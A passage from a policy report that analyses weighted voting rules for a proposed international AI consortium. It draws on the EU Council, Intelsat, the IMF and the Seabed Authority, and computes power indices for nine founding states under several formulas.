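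The clause is also easy for the large states to satisfy, since any fourth member will do. Germany, France and Italy can block a proposal if Malta joins them. The clause's main effect is probably to make large states find a small ally before they can block. In a body with fewer members and a much larger leading state, it could matter far more.

### How Italy decided the Mercosur vote

The Council's vote on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a bloc that includes Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, shows how the population count works. France had opposed the agreement for years and was trying to assemble a blocking minority. Before the vote, CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy* predicted that France, Poland, Italy, Ireland, Austria and Hungary would vote against it and that Belgium would abstain for technical reasons. Together, these countries would easily have formed a blocking minority.

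In mid-December 2025 the agreement failed to get a qualified majority, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had to postpone the signing. She then offered changes to the agricultural parts to win over Italy, according to Belga News Agency's *EU member states approve Mersocur free trade agreement*. Italy voted yes on 9 January 2026, which gave the agreement its majority, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The other expected opponents voted no, and Belgium abstained.

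| States not in favour | Population (millions) | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|
| France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland (against) | 130.3 | 28.8% |
| Belgium (abstained) | 11.9 | 2.6% |
| Total | 142.2 | 31.4% |
| Total if Italy had joined them | 201.8 | 44.6% |
| Needed to block | 158.3 | just over 35% |

Twenty-one states voted yes, well above the 15 required. The opponents' combined population was 16.1 million short of the number needed to block the decision. The political scientist Nicolai von Ondarza found it unusual to take such a significant step with so small a majority (quoted in Romano, 2026, *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven*).

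Germany, Spain, Romania and the Netherlands could also have blocked the agreement by changing sides, as Italy could, because each has more than 16.1 million people. Only five of the 21 supporters were therefore decisive in the Banzhaf index's sense. Italy got the concessions because it was the one still undecided. A power index can identify the governments able to change a result, but guessing which of them will get concessions requires knowing their preferences.

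The dispute also continued after the vote was won. The Centre for European Reform judged that the narrow result fell well short of a convincing mandate. Soon afterwards, a narrow majority of the European Parliament referred the agreement to the EU's court, a step that could delay ratification by up to two years. The Parliament might have done this even if the margin had been wider, but a consortium that must carry out its decisions quickly should not assume that a bare majority will be enough.

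### How often governments disagree

Close votes like this are rare. In *A year of Council votes*, von Ondarza (2026) counted 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026. Governments adopted 52 of these acts unanimously (53.6%) and another 19 with abstentions but no votes against (19.6%). At least one government voted no on the other 26 (about 27%). Consensus was more common in 2008, when governments took 128 of 147 decisions unanimously. Von Ondarza concludes that governments have become more willing to hold controversial votes and win them by slim majorities.

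These figures cover only public votes, and the Council rarely votes until its members have mostly agreed, so the published record never contains a rejected proposal. A blocking minority takes effect earlier, when the presidency or the Commission sees that it lacks the votes and postpones or rewrites the text. The Mercosur vote of January 2026, for example, appears in the record as a proposal that passed, with no sign of the blocking minority that had stopped it in December and obtained new terms for Italy.

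The voting rule can therefore matter even though governments often reach consensus. They negotiate knowing that if the talks fail, there will be a vote under the double majority that some of them would lose. But there is no support for inferring that a state with 12% of the voting power gets its way 12% more often or wins 12% of the arguments.

### Does voting power predict who gets the money?

Budgets are a better test than votes because they record what each member receives. According to Petróczy and Csató, Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén found in 2004 that power politics could explain as much as 90% of members' shares of the EU budget. Vera Zaporozhets and co-authors found in 2016 that the effect may be smaller, but that political power still significantly influences how the EU divides its money. Petróczy and Csató take this as a reason for political scientists to use power indices.

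The evidence that voting power brings members more EU money is suggestive but hard to interpret. Powerful members are also populous, and populous members have more farmers and more poor regions that qualify for support, so power and money could be correlated even if votes had no effect. The EU also sets its long-term budget by unanimity, which gives every member the same formal power over it. If shares of the money follow the power indices for majority votes, governments may be trading support across decisions, or the indices may just reflect population.

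An AI consortium would face a similar question when it divides computing time or contracts. The budget studies give some reason to expect that members with more votes would get more of both. The studies are much less informative about decisions that don't divide resources, such as whether to release a model.

### The complaint about preferences

Critics most often object that the indices leave out what governments want. Defenders usually reply that a treaty should not depend on current alliances, and Napel and Widgrén's strategic model gives that reply some support.

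Marcin Kleinowski's model, as Petróczy and Csató describe it, drops the assumption that all voting combinations are equally likely. It excludes some combinations because the Commission decides what the Council votes on. He found that Britain's departure substantially increased the seven most populous members' ability to build a blocking coalition. Several studies using the standard indices had also concluded that large members gained from Brexit. The two approaches therefore agree on the direction of the change, though a single example is limited evidence.

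Another way to take alliances into account is to treat allies as a single voter. Kovács and colleagues did this for six groups of EU members. Their results show that the method needs care, because two power indices can change in opposite directions for the same bloc. When Germany and France vote independently, their Banzhaf indices add up to 22.3%, but as a bloc that always votes together they have only 18.4%. On the Shapley–Shubik index, their combined share rises from 31.7% to 41.1%.

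An alliance between the two largest members, France and Germany, does not make them weaker. The absolute Banzhaf index measures how often a voter is decisive, and a bloc of two voters has an index exactly equal to the sum of their separate indices. The bloc's share of the total falls because the other members become decisive more often once France and Germany stop cancelling each other out. A designer who merges likely allies in a consortium, such as the United States and Britain, should therefore look at the absolute index as well as the shares. From the shares alone, the designer could conclude that the alliance reduces American influence when it only increases that of the remaining members.

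If Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia always voted together, the bloc would have more power than Germany on the Banzhaf index but less on the Shapley–Shubik index. Kovács and colleagues attribute this to the double majority, because the two indices always rank members in the same order when there is only one weighted count. The bloc counts as four states to Germany's one but has fewer people, and the indices give different weight to these advantages.

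The Mercosur vote suggests that such blocs are not very reliable. Germany supported the agreement and France opposed it. Poland and Hungary voted no, while Czechia and Slovakia voted yes. The EU's six founding members also split, with France against and Belgium abstaining. Of the six groups Kovács and colleagues examined, only the Nordic and Baltic one voted together. A formula designed on the assumption that France and Germany vote together would have been wrong about one of the Council's most important trade votes in years.

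## Deciding whether the leading state may block alone

In the EU Council, even Germany needs at least three partners to block a proposal from the Commission. The founders of an AI consortium would have to decide whether the United States should also need partners to block a decision. A voting formula can let the leading state pass decisions alone, let it block them alone but not pass them, or require it to have partners for both. A treaty can also combine these options by setting different thresholds for different subjects.

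### What the leading state and its partners want

The case for letting the United States pass decisions alone is that it could probably build AGI alone. Under the proposal in MacAskill's note for Forethought, the United States has a majority of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority. MacAskill argues that this would make decisions faster and the project more acceptable in Washington. The United States would also share the costs with other members and might attract foreign researchers who would not want to help build a purely American AGI.

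The partners would get much less from this arrangement. They would share the profits and have access to chips, but their votes could never change an ordinary decision. American control also conflicts with one of MacAskill's aims, to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He therefore requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions.

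A sole veto without control is a middle position. The leading state's partners cannot release its technology against its will, and it cannot act without some of them. But a veto favours whatever happens when the members decide nothing. If each large training run needs approval, an American veto can stop the project but cannot keep it going. If training continues until the members vote to stop it, the same veto lets the United States continue against everyone else's wishes. Drafters should settle this default before they argue about thresholds. They should also consider enforcement, because a state with a sole veto can block any finding that it has broken the treaty.

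Requiring the United States to find partners even to block a decision would suit members that have paid for the project and don't want a change of government in Washington to halt it. The United States would object that others could outvote it on its own security. It accepted that it could be outvoted on some decisions at ITER, but fusion research is less sensitive than AGI, and ITER's most important decisions need unanimity.

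How willing the United States is to share control may depend on what its leaders expect from AI. MacAskill thinks that if they expect something as important as electricity, a consortium will appeal to them mainly as a way to share costs. If they expect AI to improve itself extremely quickly, they would accept larger costs, and frightened allies would make stronger threats. MacAskill considers a consortium more likely in the second case, but thinks the first case itself is more likely to occur.

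### Intelsat's first rules

Intelsat is a useful precedent because the United States could have built the satellite system alone. According to Forethought, COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had already ordered the first satellite before the countries signed their agreement in 1964. But the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or host ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they could not, and negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

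The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) contains the interim rules. The United States had 61.0% of the votes, the European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits.

The governing committee made ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger majority, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the committee's rules of procedure. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which meant a total of at least 73.5.

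The other members had only 39 votes, so the United States could block a decision alone. Europe could also block one if it stayed united, because the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 69.5 votes. Europe could still block if Italy, with its 2.2 votes, sided with the Americans, but not if Britain, France or Germany did.

The treaty limited how long Europe could hold up the first global system. If the committee had not agreed on the type of satellite after 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. The same reduction applied to decisions on particular budget items, contracts and launches for the early satellites. Britain had 8.4 votes, 0.1 too few to supply the margin by itself.

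The table treats Europe as one voter and Canada, Australia and Japan as another, and shows each group's Banzhaf index.

| Group | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50% | 60% |
| Europe | 30.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 0% | 20% |

In the first 60 days, a decision needed the support of both the United States and Europe, and the other three countries' votes made no difference. After that, the United States could pass a decision with either Europe or the other three, so Europe had no more power than those three countries, which together had less than a third as many votes.

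### Room for newcomers

The treaty reduced every founder's share in proportion when new members joined, but capped the newcomers' combined share at 17%. The American share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61.0, or about 50.6%. Forethought puts this floor at 50.5% and describes it as a guaranteed veto, but it also let the United States keep passing ordinary decisions alone.

The 17% limit did not protect Europe's blocking power. The required margin stayed at 12.5 while European votes shrank, and newcomers could help supply that margin. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could have passed a major decision with them, Canada, Australia and Japan, even if every European member opposed it. At the full 17%, the United States and the newcomers could have passed one without any other founder.

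Most decisions were nevertheless unanimous, according to Forethought. The treaty required the committee to try for unanimity before voting. The unanimity is weak evidence that the thresholds did not matter, because the Europeans knew during the negotiations that they could lose their veto after 60 days. The United States also got the decision it probably cared about most, which was Intelsat's choice of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the equator and could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations than the lower satellites that the telephone company AT&T was developing.

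### The 40% cap

The United States had promised in 1964 to negotiate permanent rules later, in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. It convened the conference in 1969, and the new rules took effect in February 1973, three years after the original target. The delay helped the United States because the favourable interim rules stayed in force during it.

The new rules, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), capped any board member's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other board members. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

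- At least four board members voted for it, with at least two thirds of all the votes.
- All but three board members voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but the other members could use the all-but-three rule to override it unless three of them took its side. A large state similarly needs three partners to block under the EU's four-member clause. European members could also block if at least four of them together held more than a third of the votes.

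| Rule | Could the United States pass alone? | Could it block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1964, ordinary decisions | yes | yes |
| 1964, major decisions | no, needed 12.5 more votes, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | yes |
| 1973, important decisions, with the full 40% | no, needed three partners with about 27% of the votes, or all but three members | no, needed three partners |

Overriding the United States was still difficult. The treaty aimed for a board of about 20, not counting up to five extra seats for regional groups. On a board of 20, 17 members would have had to vote against the United States, which could prevent this by finding three allies among the other 19.

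The United States could also have prevented the change, because the permanent agreement needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, who together held at least two thirds of the interim shares, and the United States alone had more than half of those shares. It gave up control that the interim treaty would have let it keep. Forethought suggests that the United States cared most about early decisions, and that all sides expected its technological lead to shrink. An AI consortium could copy this bargain, but the leading state would have less reason to accept it if its lead were growing.

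### The IMF's 85% threshold

Intelsat gave its leading state a very large share of the votes, but a high threshold can give one state a sole veto with a far smaller share, as it does at the IMF. The United States has had 16.5% of the IMF's votes since 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. Amending the IMF's founding treaty or changing its members' subscriptions takes 85% of the votes, so a member with more than 15% can block either change, and only the United States has that much.

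The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives a higher figure for the American share, 17.43%, which seems to be its share of the subscriptions. The IMF divides about 5% of its votes equally among all members, which explains most of the difference. The veto does not cover loans, which need only a simple majority, or some other decisions, which need 70%.

The United States can also use its veto to protect the share of votes that gives it the veto. No change in the shares is possible without American support, as *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) points out. G20 leaders wanted an agreement by autumn 2019, but the paper predicted an agreement to disagree because of the American position.

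The IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in all subscriptions in December 2023, and the Biden administration had supported a broad increase, according to Trends MENA. Because every subscription would have risen by the same percentage, the American share would not have fallen. The increase does not appear to have taken effect. The IMF still lists the American subscription at about 83 billion special drawing rights (its unit of account), and its page on voting power still refers to the increases of 2016. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, considers the IMF's resources sufficient.

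The World Bank's four lending, investment and insurance bodies show how much the threshold affects whether one state can block a decision alone. The American shares come from the World Bank's *United States* and the thresholds from Forethought's review.

| World Bank body | US votes | Share of votes needed to amend its treaty | Can the US block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 16.05% | 85% | yes |
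| International Finance Corporation | 16.96% | 85% | yes |
| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency | 14.81% | two thirds | no |
| International Development Association | 9.56% | 80% | no |

At the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the United States would lose its veto if its voting share fell by just over one percentage point. A leading state with such a narrow margin has a strong reason to resist new members and new subscriptions.

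A high threshold also makes the leading state less able to get decisions passed. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 2002 study by Leech, which found that the United States had much more power in the IMF than its votes suggested, but that the 85% rule severely limited effective decisions. The United States' power index falls steeply as the threshold rises, even though it gains a veto, because a high threshold also lets many groups of smaller members block.

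If nine founders copied the 85% threshold, both the United States and Japan would have a veto, because Japan would have just over 15% of the votes under either population or square-root weights. For only the United States to have a veto, the threshold would have to be between about 55.3% and 83.7% with population weights, or between about 74.5% and 84.6% with square-root weights.

### Did voting keep the United States out of the Seabed Authority?

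The history of the International Seabed Authority only partly supports the view that the United States will refuse to join a body without weighted votes, a conclusion Forethought tentatively draws in an informal review. When President Ronald Reagan rejected the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, he complained that the United States would have too little say over seabed mining, but he also objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of technology and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent.

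A 1994 agreement changed these rules, largely to win over the United States and other industrial countries. It reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the world's largest economy, in a group of four major consumers of the metals found in the seabed. Important council decisions need two thirds of the members voting, and they fail if a majority in any of the council's groups opposes them. The United States could therefore have blocked a decision with two partners from its group.

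The voting rules were one of the original obstacles, but President Bill Clinton's administration accepted a body with equal votes and a shared veto when it signed the 1994 agreement. It sent the agreement to the Senate, which never held a final vote on it. Opponents have objected to royalties and a loss of sovereignty as well as to the voting rules. An AI consortium's formula may likewise have to satisfy legislators, not only the diplomats who negotiate it.

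### Caps, floors and margins

A drafter could copy several of these bodies' rules, but each can fail if its numbers don't suit the membership. A cap on the leading state's votes removes its sole veto only if the cap is low enough. Intelsat's 40% cap still allowed the United States more than the third of votes needed to block a two-thirds majority, so the all-but-three rule, not the cap, ended the American veto.

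The treaty also has to specify what happens to the votes above the cap. If it cancels them, a member with 61 of 100 votes would keep 40 of the remaining 79, which is still a majority. Sharing the excess among the other members avoids this. A leading state could still get around the cap by controlling how a dependent ally votes.

A floor reassures the leading state that enlargement will not take away its control. Intelsat created one by limiting the newcomers' total share to 17%, and the other founders also gave up some of their share to make room. Such a limit becomes hard to defend if a major power wants to join later. If an AI consortium copied it and China joined, China would have to share that 17% with every other newcomer.

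The "leader plus x%" rule, which Intelsat used with margins of 12.5 and 8.5, ensures that the leading state needs some support from other members to pass a decision, but it prevents the leading state from blocking alone only up to a certain vote share. If the leading state has L% of the votes, the threshold is L + x and the other members have 100 − L. The leading state therefore has a sole veto when L exceeds (100 − x)/2, which is 43.75% with a margin of 12.5.

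If L falls below 37.5%, the same margin puts the threshold below one half, so two opposing groups could both pass their proposals. If L is very high, the threshold can exceed 100%, making it impossible to pass anything. For example, if votes were proportional to computing power and the United States had 93%, a decision would need 105.5% of the votes. A treaty that uses this rule should therefore set a minimum and a maximum threshold.

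### Deadlines and minimum numbers of blockers

A time-limited threshold protects a project from endless delay, but the leading state may wait for the deadline. Members could also argue about whether a revised proposal restarts the clock. Intelsat's deadline made action easier, which suited choosing a satellite. The same rule would be dangerous for releasing an AI model if members were waiting for safety tests. A consortium could instead allow a small group to delay a release for 60 days and require a larger group to extend the delay.

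Requiring a minimum number of blockers prevents the leading state from blocking a decision alone. This safeguard can fail if the leading state has many close allies. For example, four of the nine founders are intelligence partners of the United States, which would need only three of them to join it to satisfy Intelsat's rule.

The number of members needed to block a decision also has to suit the size of the body. An all-but-three rule required 17 of 20 members at Intelsat, but would require only six of nine in the consortium. Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand could then override the United States, Japan and Germany, although those six have only 28% of the nine founders' population. An all-but-one rule would be closer to Intelsat's original proportion and would let the United States block with a single partner.

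### Who decides what is a major decision?

A separate list of major decisions lets the leading state run the project day to day while its partners share control of the most important choices. MacAskill's list includes which company builds the AI, limits on the values it may have, when to deploy it, when to release its weights, and whether a country has broken the rules. In the summary of his proposal, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. His draft treaty leaves out the founder condition. Including it would let any four of the nine founders block a major decision, however few votes they had.

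Some important choices are not clearly on the list. The draft requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a general safety policy, but it does not list starting or pausing a particular training run. If the policy does not cover such a decision, the United States could make it by simple majority. Members could also disagree about whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project to write code or train its successor.

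The leading state could exploit these gaps by dividing a major decision into several ordinary ones. Under Intelsat's interim rules, COMSAT needed the committee's approval only for contracts above $500,000, so it could in principle have split a large contract into smaller ones.

Someone also has to settle disputes about which list a decision belongs on. If a simple majority settles them, a state with 52% of the votes can classify any decision as ordinary, and the list protects nobody. In the early UN Security Council, permanent members sometimes used what diplomats called the double veto, vetoing a ruling that a question was procedural and then vetoing the question itself.

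Intelsat's 1973 rules avoided both problems by letting the board's chair decide whether a question was procedural or substantive. Two thirds of the members present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule the chair. Under such a rule, it matters who appoints the chair. An AI consortium could use a similar rule, but it would be safer for the treaty to state that doubtful cases are treated as major.

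### When the leading state controls the computers

No voting formula can stop a state that controls the project's computers from ignoring a vote. A state can also use its own laws to pressure the organisation. SpaceNews reported that when an American bill threatened Intelsat's privatisation plans, the board warned that the United States could be expelled if it broke the Intelsat agreements, and looked into other countries that could host the privatised company. Moving an AI consortium's headquarters would be much easier than moving its data centres.

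MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States, giving every founding government access to switches that shut them down, and, if technically feasible, dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders so that two thirds of them must agree to unlock the model. It is unclear whether one government could use the shutdown switches alone. If it could, even New Zealand could veto the whole project by itself, whatever the voting formula. Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than a running one, because running the model requires usable weights, which the state that controls the computers might be able to copy.

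## The formulas tested on a nine-member consortium

Nine founders can cast only 512 combinations of yes and no votes, few enough to list in full under any formula. The voting power figures below are this report's own calculations and use rounded populations.

The calculations compare four rules:

- **EU rule.** A decision passes if at least five members with at least 65% of the population vote for it. (The EU's 55% of nine members is 4.95, which rounds up to five.) The four-member clause also lets any six members pass a decision, whatever their population, because at most three members are then left to oppose it.
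- **EU rule without the clause.** A decision needs five members and 65% of the population, with no exception.
- **Square-root rule.** Votes are proportional to the square root of population, and a decision needs 69% of them, which is about what the Jagiellonian formulas recommend for these nine countries.
- **MacAskill's rule for major decisions.** A decision needs two thirds of the votes, which follow investment, and the support of six of the nine founders. The first calculation assumes that only founders vote.

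| | EU rule | EU rule without the clause | Square-root rule | MacAskill's rule, major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations that pass, out of 512 | 188 | 150 | 87 | 93 |
| **Banzhaf index** | | | | |
| United States | 20.3% | 35.0% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Japan | 12.1% | 11.2% | 16.7% | 9.4% |
| Germany | 11.4% | 10.3% | 13.2% | 9.4% |
| United Kingdom | 10.3% | 8.9% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| South Korea | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
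| Canada | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Australia | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Netherlands | 8.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| New Zealand | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 9.4% |
| **Other measures for the United States** | | | | |
| Partners it needs to block | three | none | one, but not New Zealand | none |
| Power to prevent | 61% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Power to initiate | 35% | 41% | 20% | 22% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 20.3% | 53.5% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
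| **Smallest share of the population that can pass a decision** | 28% | 65% | 55% | 64% |

Readers can check these figures with the shortcut for counting decisive cases. Under the EU rule, 130 combinations have six or more members and pass automatically. Another 58 have exactly five members and enough population to pass, and all of those include the United States, because the other eight countries have only 55% of the population. The United States is in 151 of these 188 winning combinations, so it is decisive in 2 × 151 − 188 = 114 cases. New Zealand is in 117 and is decisive in 46. The nine members have 562 decisive cases in total, which gives the United States 20.3% and New Zealand 8.2%.

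Rounding the populations makes little difference. With the latest national estimates, one more combination passes under each version of the EU rule, and no additional ones pass under the other two rules. No member's Banzhaf index changes by more than 0.3 percentage points.

### How the four-member clause removes the American veto

Without the four-member clause, the United States can block any decision alone, because its eight partners together fall short of 65% of the population. With the clause, any six partners can pass a decision against the United States. The clause allows 38 more combinations of members to pass a decision, and 37 of those overrule the United States. In the remaining one, the United States and its five smallest partners overrule Japan, Germany and Britain.

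Most researchers leave the clause out of their EU calculations because it affects so few combinations. *Brexit* (2018) found only 10 such combinations when the EU had 28 members. In the nine-member consortium, the clause affects 38 out of 512, or 7%. If the consortium used the EU's rule, leaving the clause out of the calculation would make it appear that the United States had 35% of the power and a veto, when it would have 20% and no veto.

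The difference has two causes. First, four members are 15% of the EU Council but 44% of a body of nine, so the clause is much harder to meet in the consortium. Second, no EU member has more than 35% of the population, so none could block alone even without the clause, whereas the United States has 45% of the consortium's population and could block alone if the clause were removed.

A designer can adjust this protection by changing how many members a blocking minority must include. If the treaty required two, the United States would lose its formal veto, but 99% of passing decisions would still fail if it changed its vote to no. With three, its power to prevent would be 89% and its Banzhaf index 30%. With four, these would fall to 61% and 20%. The drop from three to four is by far the largest because six partners could then outvote the United States, and there are many more ways to choose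 six of the eight partners than seven.

The drawback is that decisions can pass with little of the population behind them. The six smallest members have 28% of the consortium's people, but under the EU rule with its clause they could outvote the United States, Japan and Germany. If a blocking minority needed only three members, the least populous winning group would be the seven smallest members, with 39% of the people. None of the other rules in the table lets countries with less than half of the population pass anything. Citizens of the three largest countries would have good reason to object, and so would their governments, which would probably pay most of the costs.

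Even these percentages overstate public support, because they count everyone in a country as agreeing with its delegate. Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe a hypothetical seven-state union where four states with 52% of the people pass a decision under a double majority with both quotas at one half. Only 39% of citizens support it, because the largest state's delegate votes yes on behalf of an almost evenly divided population.

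### When a member makes the proposal

The table uses the EU rule for proposals from the European Commission. The stricter rule for other proposals would require seven of the nine members and 65% of the population. It has no four-member clause, so the United States would regain its veto.

Only 37 of the 512 combinations would pass, and all of them include the United States. Its Banzhaf index would nevertheless be 18%, lower than under the version with the clause. The other eight members would have about 10% each.

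A consortium that copied both EU rules would therefore give the United States a veto over proposals from its partners but not over proposals from a neutral secretariat. If it had no such secretariat, every proposal would come from a member and be subject to the American veto. The negotiators could easily create this broader veto by accident, because they might spend months on the 55% and 65% quotas without noticing that the clause they relied on never applied.

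### One ally short of a veto

Under the square-root rule, the United States has 24.3% of the power, close to its 25.5% share of the votes. It cannot block a decision alone, because its partners have 74.5% of the votes and a decision needs 69%. But it can block one if any partner except New Zealand joins it, because the remaining partners fall short of 69% if they lose more than 5.5 percentage points. New Zealand has 3.1% of the votes, and every other partner has more than 5.5%.

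Only two of the 87 winning combinations leave out the United States. One contains all eight partners, and the other contains all but New Zealand. Blocking a proposal is much harder for the partners without American help. It takes at least three of them, because Japan and Germany together have too few votes.

Lowering the quota from 69% to two thirds helps a little. The Netherlands and Australia would then also be too small to complete an American blocking minority, and Canada would be the smallest ally that could. The number of winning combinations would rise from 87 to 105, and the United States' power to prevent would fall from 95% to 92%. Members' shares of power would also match their votes more closely. There seems to be no good reason to prefer 69% unless the members want decisions to be harder to pass.

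Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe an imaginary union, similar to this consortium, with one state of 80 million people and eight of 10 million each. If votes are proportional to population and a simple majority decides, the large state gets its way unless all eight others oppose it, which would happen one time in 256 if they voted at random. Square-root weights reduce the large state's share of the votes from 50% to 26%. It then needs the support of three small states to pass a proposal by simple majority, or four if the quota is 54%.

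Their example does not include a quota as high as 69%. At that quota, the eight small states could still pass a decision against the large one, but seven could not, so the large state could block with one ally. This nearly matches the result for the nine founders, which suggests that it comes from having one very large member among nine rather than from the particular populations of Japan or Canada.

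Needing one ally would constrain the United States more on some decisions than on others. It could probably find a partner to help delay a risky release, but it might struggle to find one to help stop an investigation into its own conduct. Even then, it would need to persuade only one of seven governments, most of which depend on it for their defence, whereas under the EU rule it would need three.

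### MacAskill's rule with only the founders voting

Under the proposal in MacAskill's note for Forethought, the United States holds 52 of the founders' 67 percentage points of equity. If only the founders vote, it has 77.6% of the votes and can therefore make ordinary decisions alone.

On major decisions, the United States meets the two-thirds quota of votes alone, and its partners cannot meet it without the United States, so the partners gain no power from the count of votes. A major decision therefore passes if the United States and at least five partners support it, which can happen in 93 combinations. The United States is the only member that can block a major decision alone, but any four partners can block one together.

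Each partner has 9.4% of the power. Japan and Germany buy more equity than New Zealand, which brings them more profit but no more influence over major decisions. This is generous to New Zealand, but it might be a problem for the project's finances, because a founder could pay less without losing any power, as long as it remained a founder.

The note's 1% threshold for a seat on the board of governors could also make the founders' count harder to satisfy. If the eight partners divided their 15% by population, the Netherlands and New Zealand would not qualify. If only founders with a seat could vote, a major decision would need six of the remaining seven, and any two of those could block it. The treaty should specify whether a founder without a seat counts as a founder in these votes.

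### When other countries' equity carries votes

The other 33% of the equity consists of 23% that later investors can buy and 10% reserved for countries in good standing. The 23% carries votes only if countries buy it. Whether the 10% carries votes is less clear, because the note says that equity determines voting share but does not list votes among the benefits for non-members.

The United States keeps its majority on ordinary decisions and its veto on major ones however much of this equity carries votes, because its 52% is more than half of the total even if every share does. The amount of voting equity can affect whether the United States needs other members' votes to reach two thirds, in addition to their agreement as founders.

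Up to 11 percentage points of outside equity can carry votes before the United States falls below two thirds of the votes. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried votes and companies bought the rest, the United States would still have 67.5%, and the founders' count would remain the only check on it.

Larger purchases by countries may not make a difference either. Suppose that China, which the note invites to join, bought the whole 23%, that the 10% had no votes, and that the eight partners divided their 15% equally. China would have 23 of 90 votes, or 26%. A major decision would need 60 votes and the agreement of the United States and five partners, but those six would already have 61.4 votes between them. China's votes could therefore never affect a decision of either kind. Luxembourg was in the same position in 1958, but it had one seventeenth of the votes, while China would have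 about a quarter.

If the partners divide their shares equally, the vote count begins to matter only when more than about 92% of all the equity carries votes. If they divided their shares by population, the threshold would be about 86%, because the five smallest would have fewer votes.

If all the equity carried votes, a major decision would need 66.7% of it. The United States and five of its eight equal partners would be 5.3 percentage points short, so outside countries would gain some influence. The United States and all eight partners would have exactly 67%, just enough to pass a decision without them. If the outside countries always voted together, the Banzhaf index would be 19.8% for the United States, 19.4% for the outside bloc and 7.6% for each of the other founders. Only 9% of voter combinations would then pass a major decision, half the share that pass when only the founders vote.

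### The count missing from the draft treaty

The proposal's summary includes the founders' count, but the draft treaty does not. This looks like an oversight, because MacAskill says the major decisions are meant to place "meaningful constraints on US power".

The omission removes those constraints when only the founders vote. The United States has 77.6% of the votes, so it can pass major decisions alone, and the distinction between major and ordinary decisions has no effect. Its partners have no power over when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights.

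The draft also counts amendments to the treaty and the exclusion of willing applicants as major decisions. The United States could therefore rewrite the treaty alone. It could also reject countries whose purchases would bring its share of the votes below two thirds, and so keep this power indefinitely. Selling more equity is not on the list of major decisions, so an American majority could presumably also decide when to sell it.

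If outside countries did buy enough votes, the draft would protect them better than it would protect the founders. In the example with China, the United States and China could pass a major decision even if all eight original partners opposed it. China's Banzhaf index would be 21%, compared with zero under the version in the summary, and each of the eight partners would have 4% instead of 9%. The founders' count protects existing members partly at the expense of later ones. Including or omitting it affects the partners far more than a few percentage points of equity would, and it should be in the treaty text if the founders want it.

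### Similar shares of power, with and without a veto

The United States has almost the same Banzhaf index under the square-root rule (24.3%) as under MacAskill's rule for major decisions (24.9%). However, it needs an ally to block a decision under the square-root rule but not under MacAskill's, a difference that the index alone doesn't show.

Under MacAskill's rule, no major decision can pass without the United States, but the index does not show this because it measures each member's share of all decisive cases. Of the 93 winning combinations, 56 contain exactly six founders. If any of the six leaves, the decision fails, so all six are decisive. The American share is small because the eight partners have 280 decisive cases between them, compared with 93 for the United States.

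The IMF is a more extreme example. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, the United States has a Banzhaf index of 23.3% when a decision needs half of the votes. When a decision needs 85%, the American index is 2.90%, the same to two decimal places as those of Japan, China and Germany. Of the four, only the United States can block a decision alone at that threshold.

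Coleman's power to prevent shows the difference more directly. For the United States it is 61% under the EU rule with the four-member clause, 95% under the square-root rule and 100% under the other two rules. Even this measure makes the square-root rule look very close to a veto, because the measure assumes that the partners vote at random, so seven or eight of them rarely agree. If they do agree, the United States cannot stop them under the square-root rule, but it can under MacAskill's.

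The Shapley–Shubik index also separates the two rules. It gives the United States 30.0% under the square-root rule and 44.4% under MacAskill's, because it puts more weight on cases in which nearly everyone else has already agreed, which is when a veto has the most effect. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* advises against using the index for the IMF because it underestimates the power of the largest member in a body with many tiny ones. The consortium does not have many tiny members, so the index is a useful check here. The simplest precaution, though, is to check whether any member can block alone, which requires no index.

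### Keynes's warning to the United States

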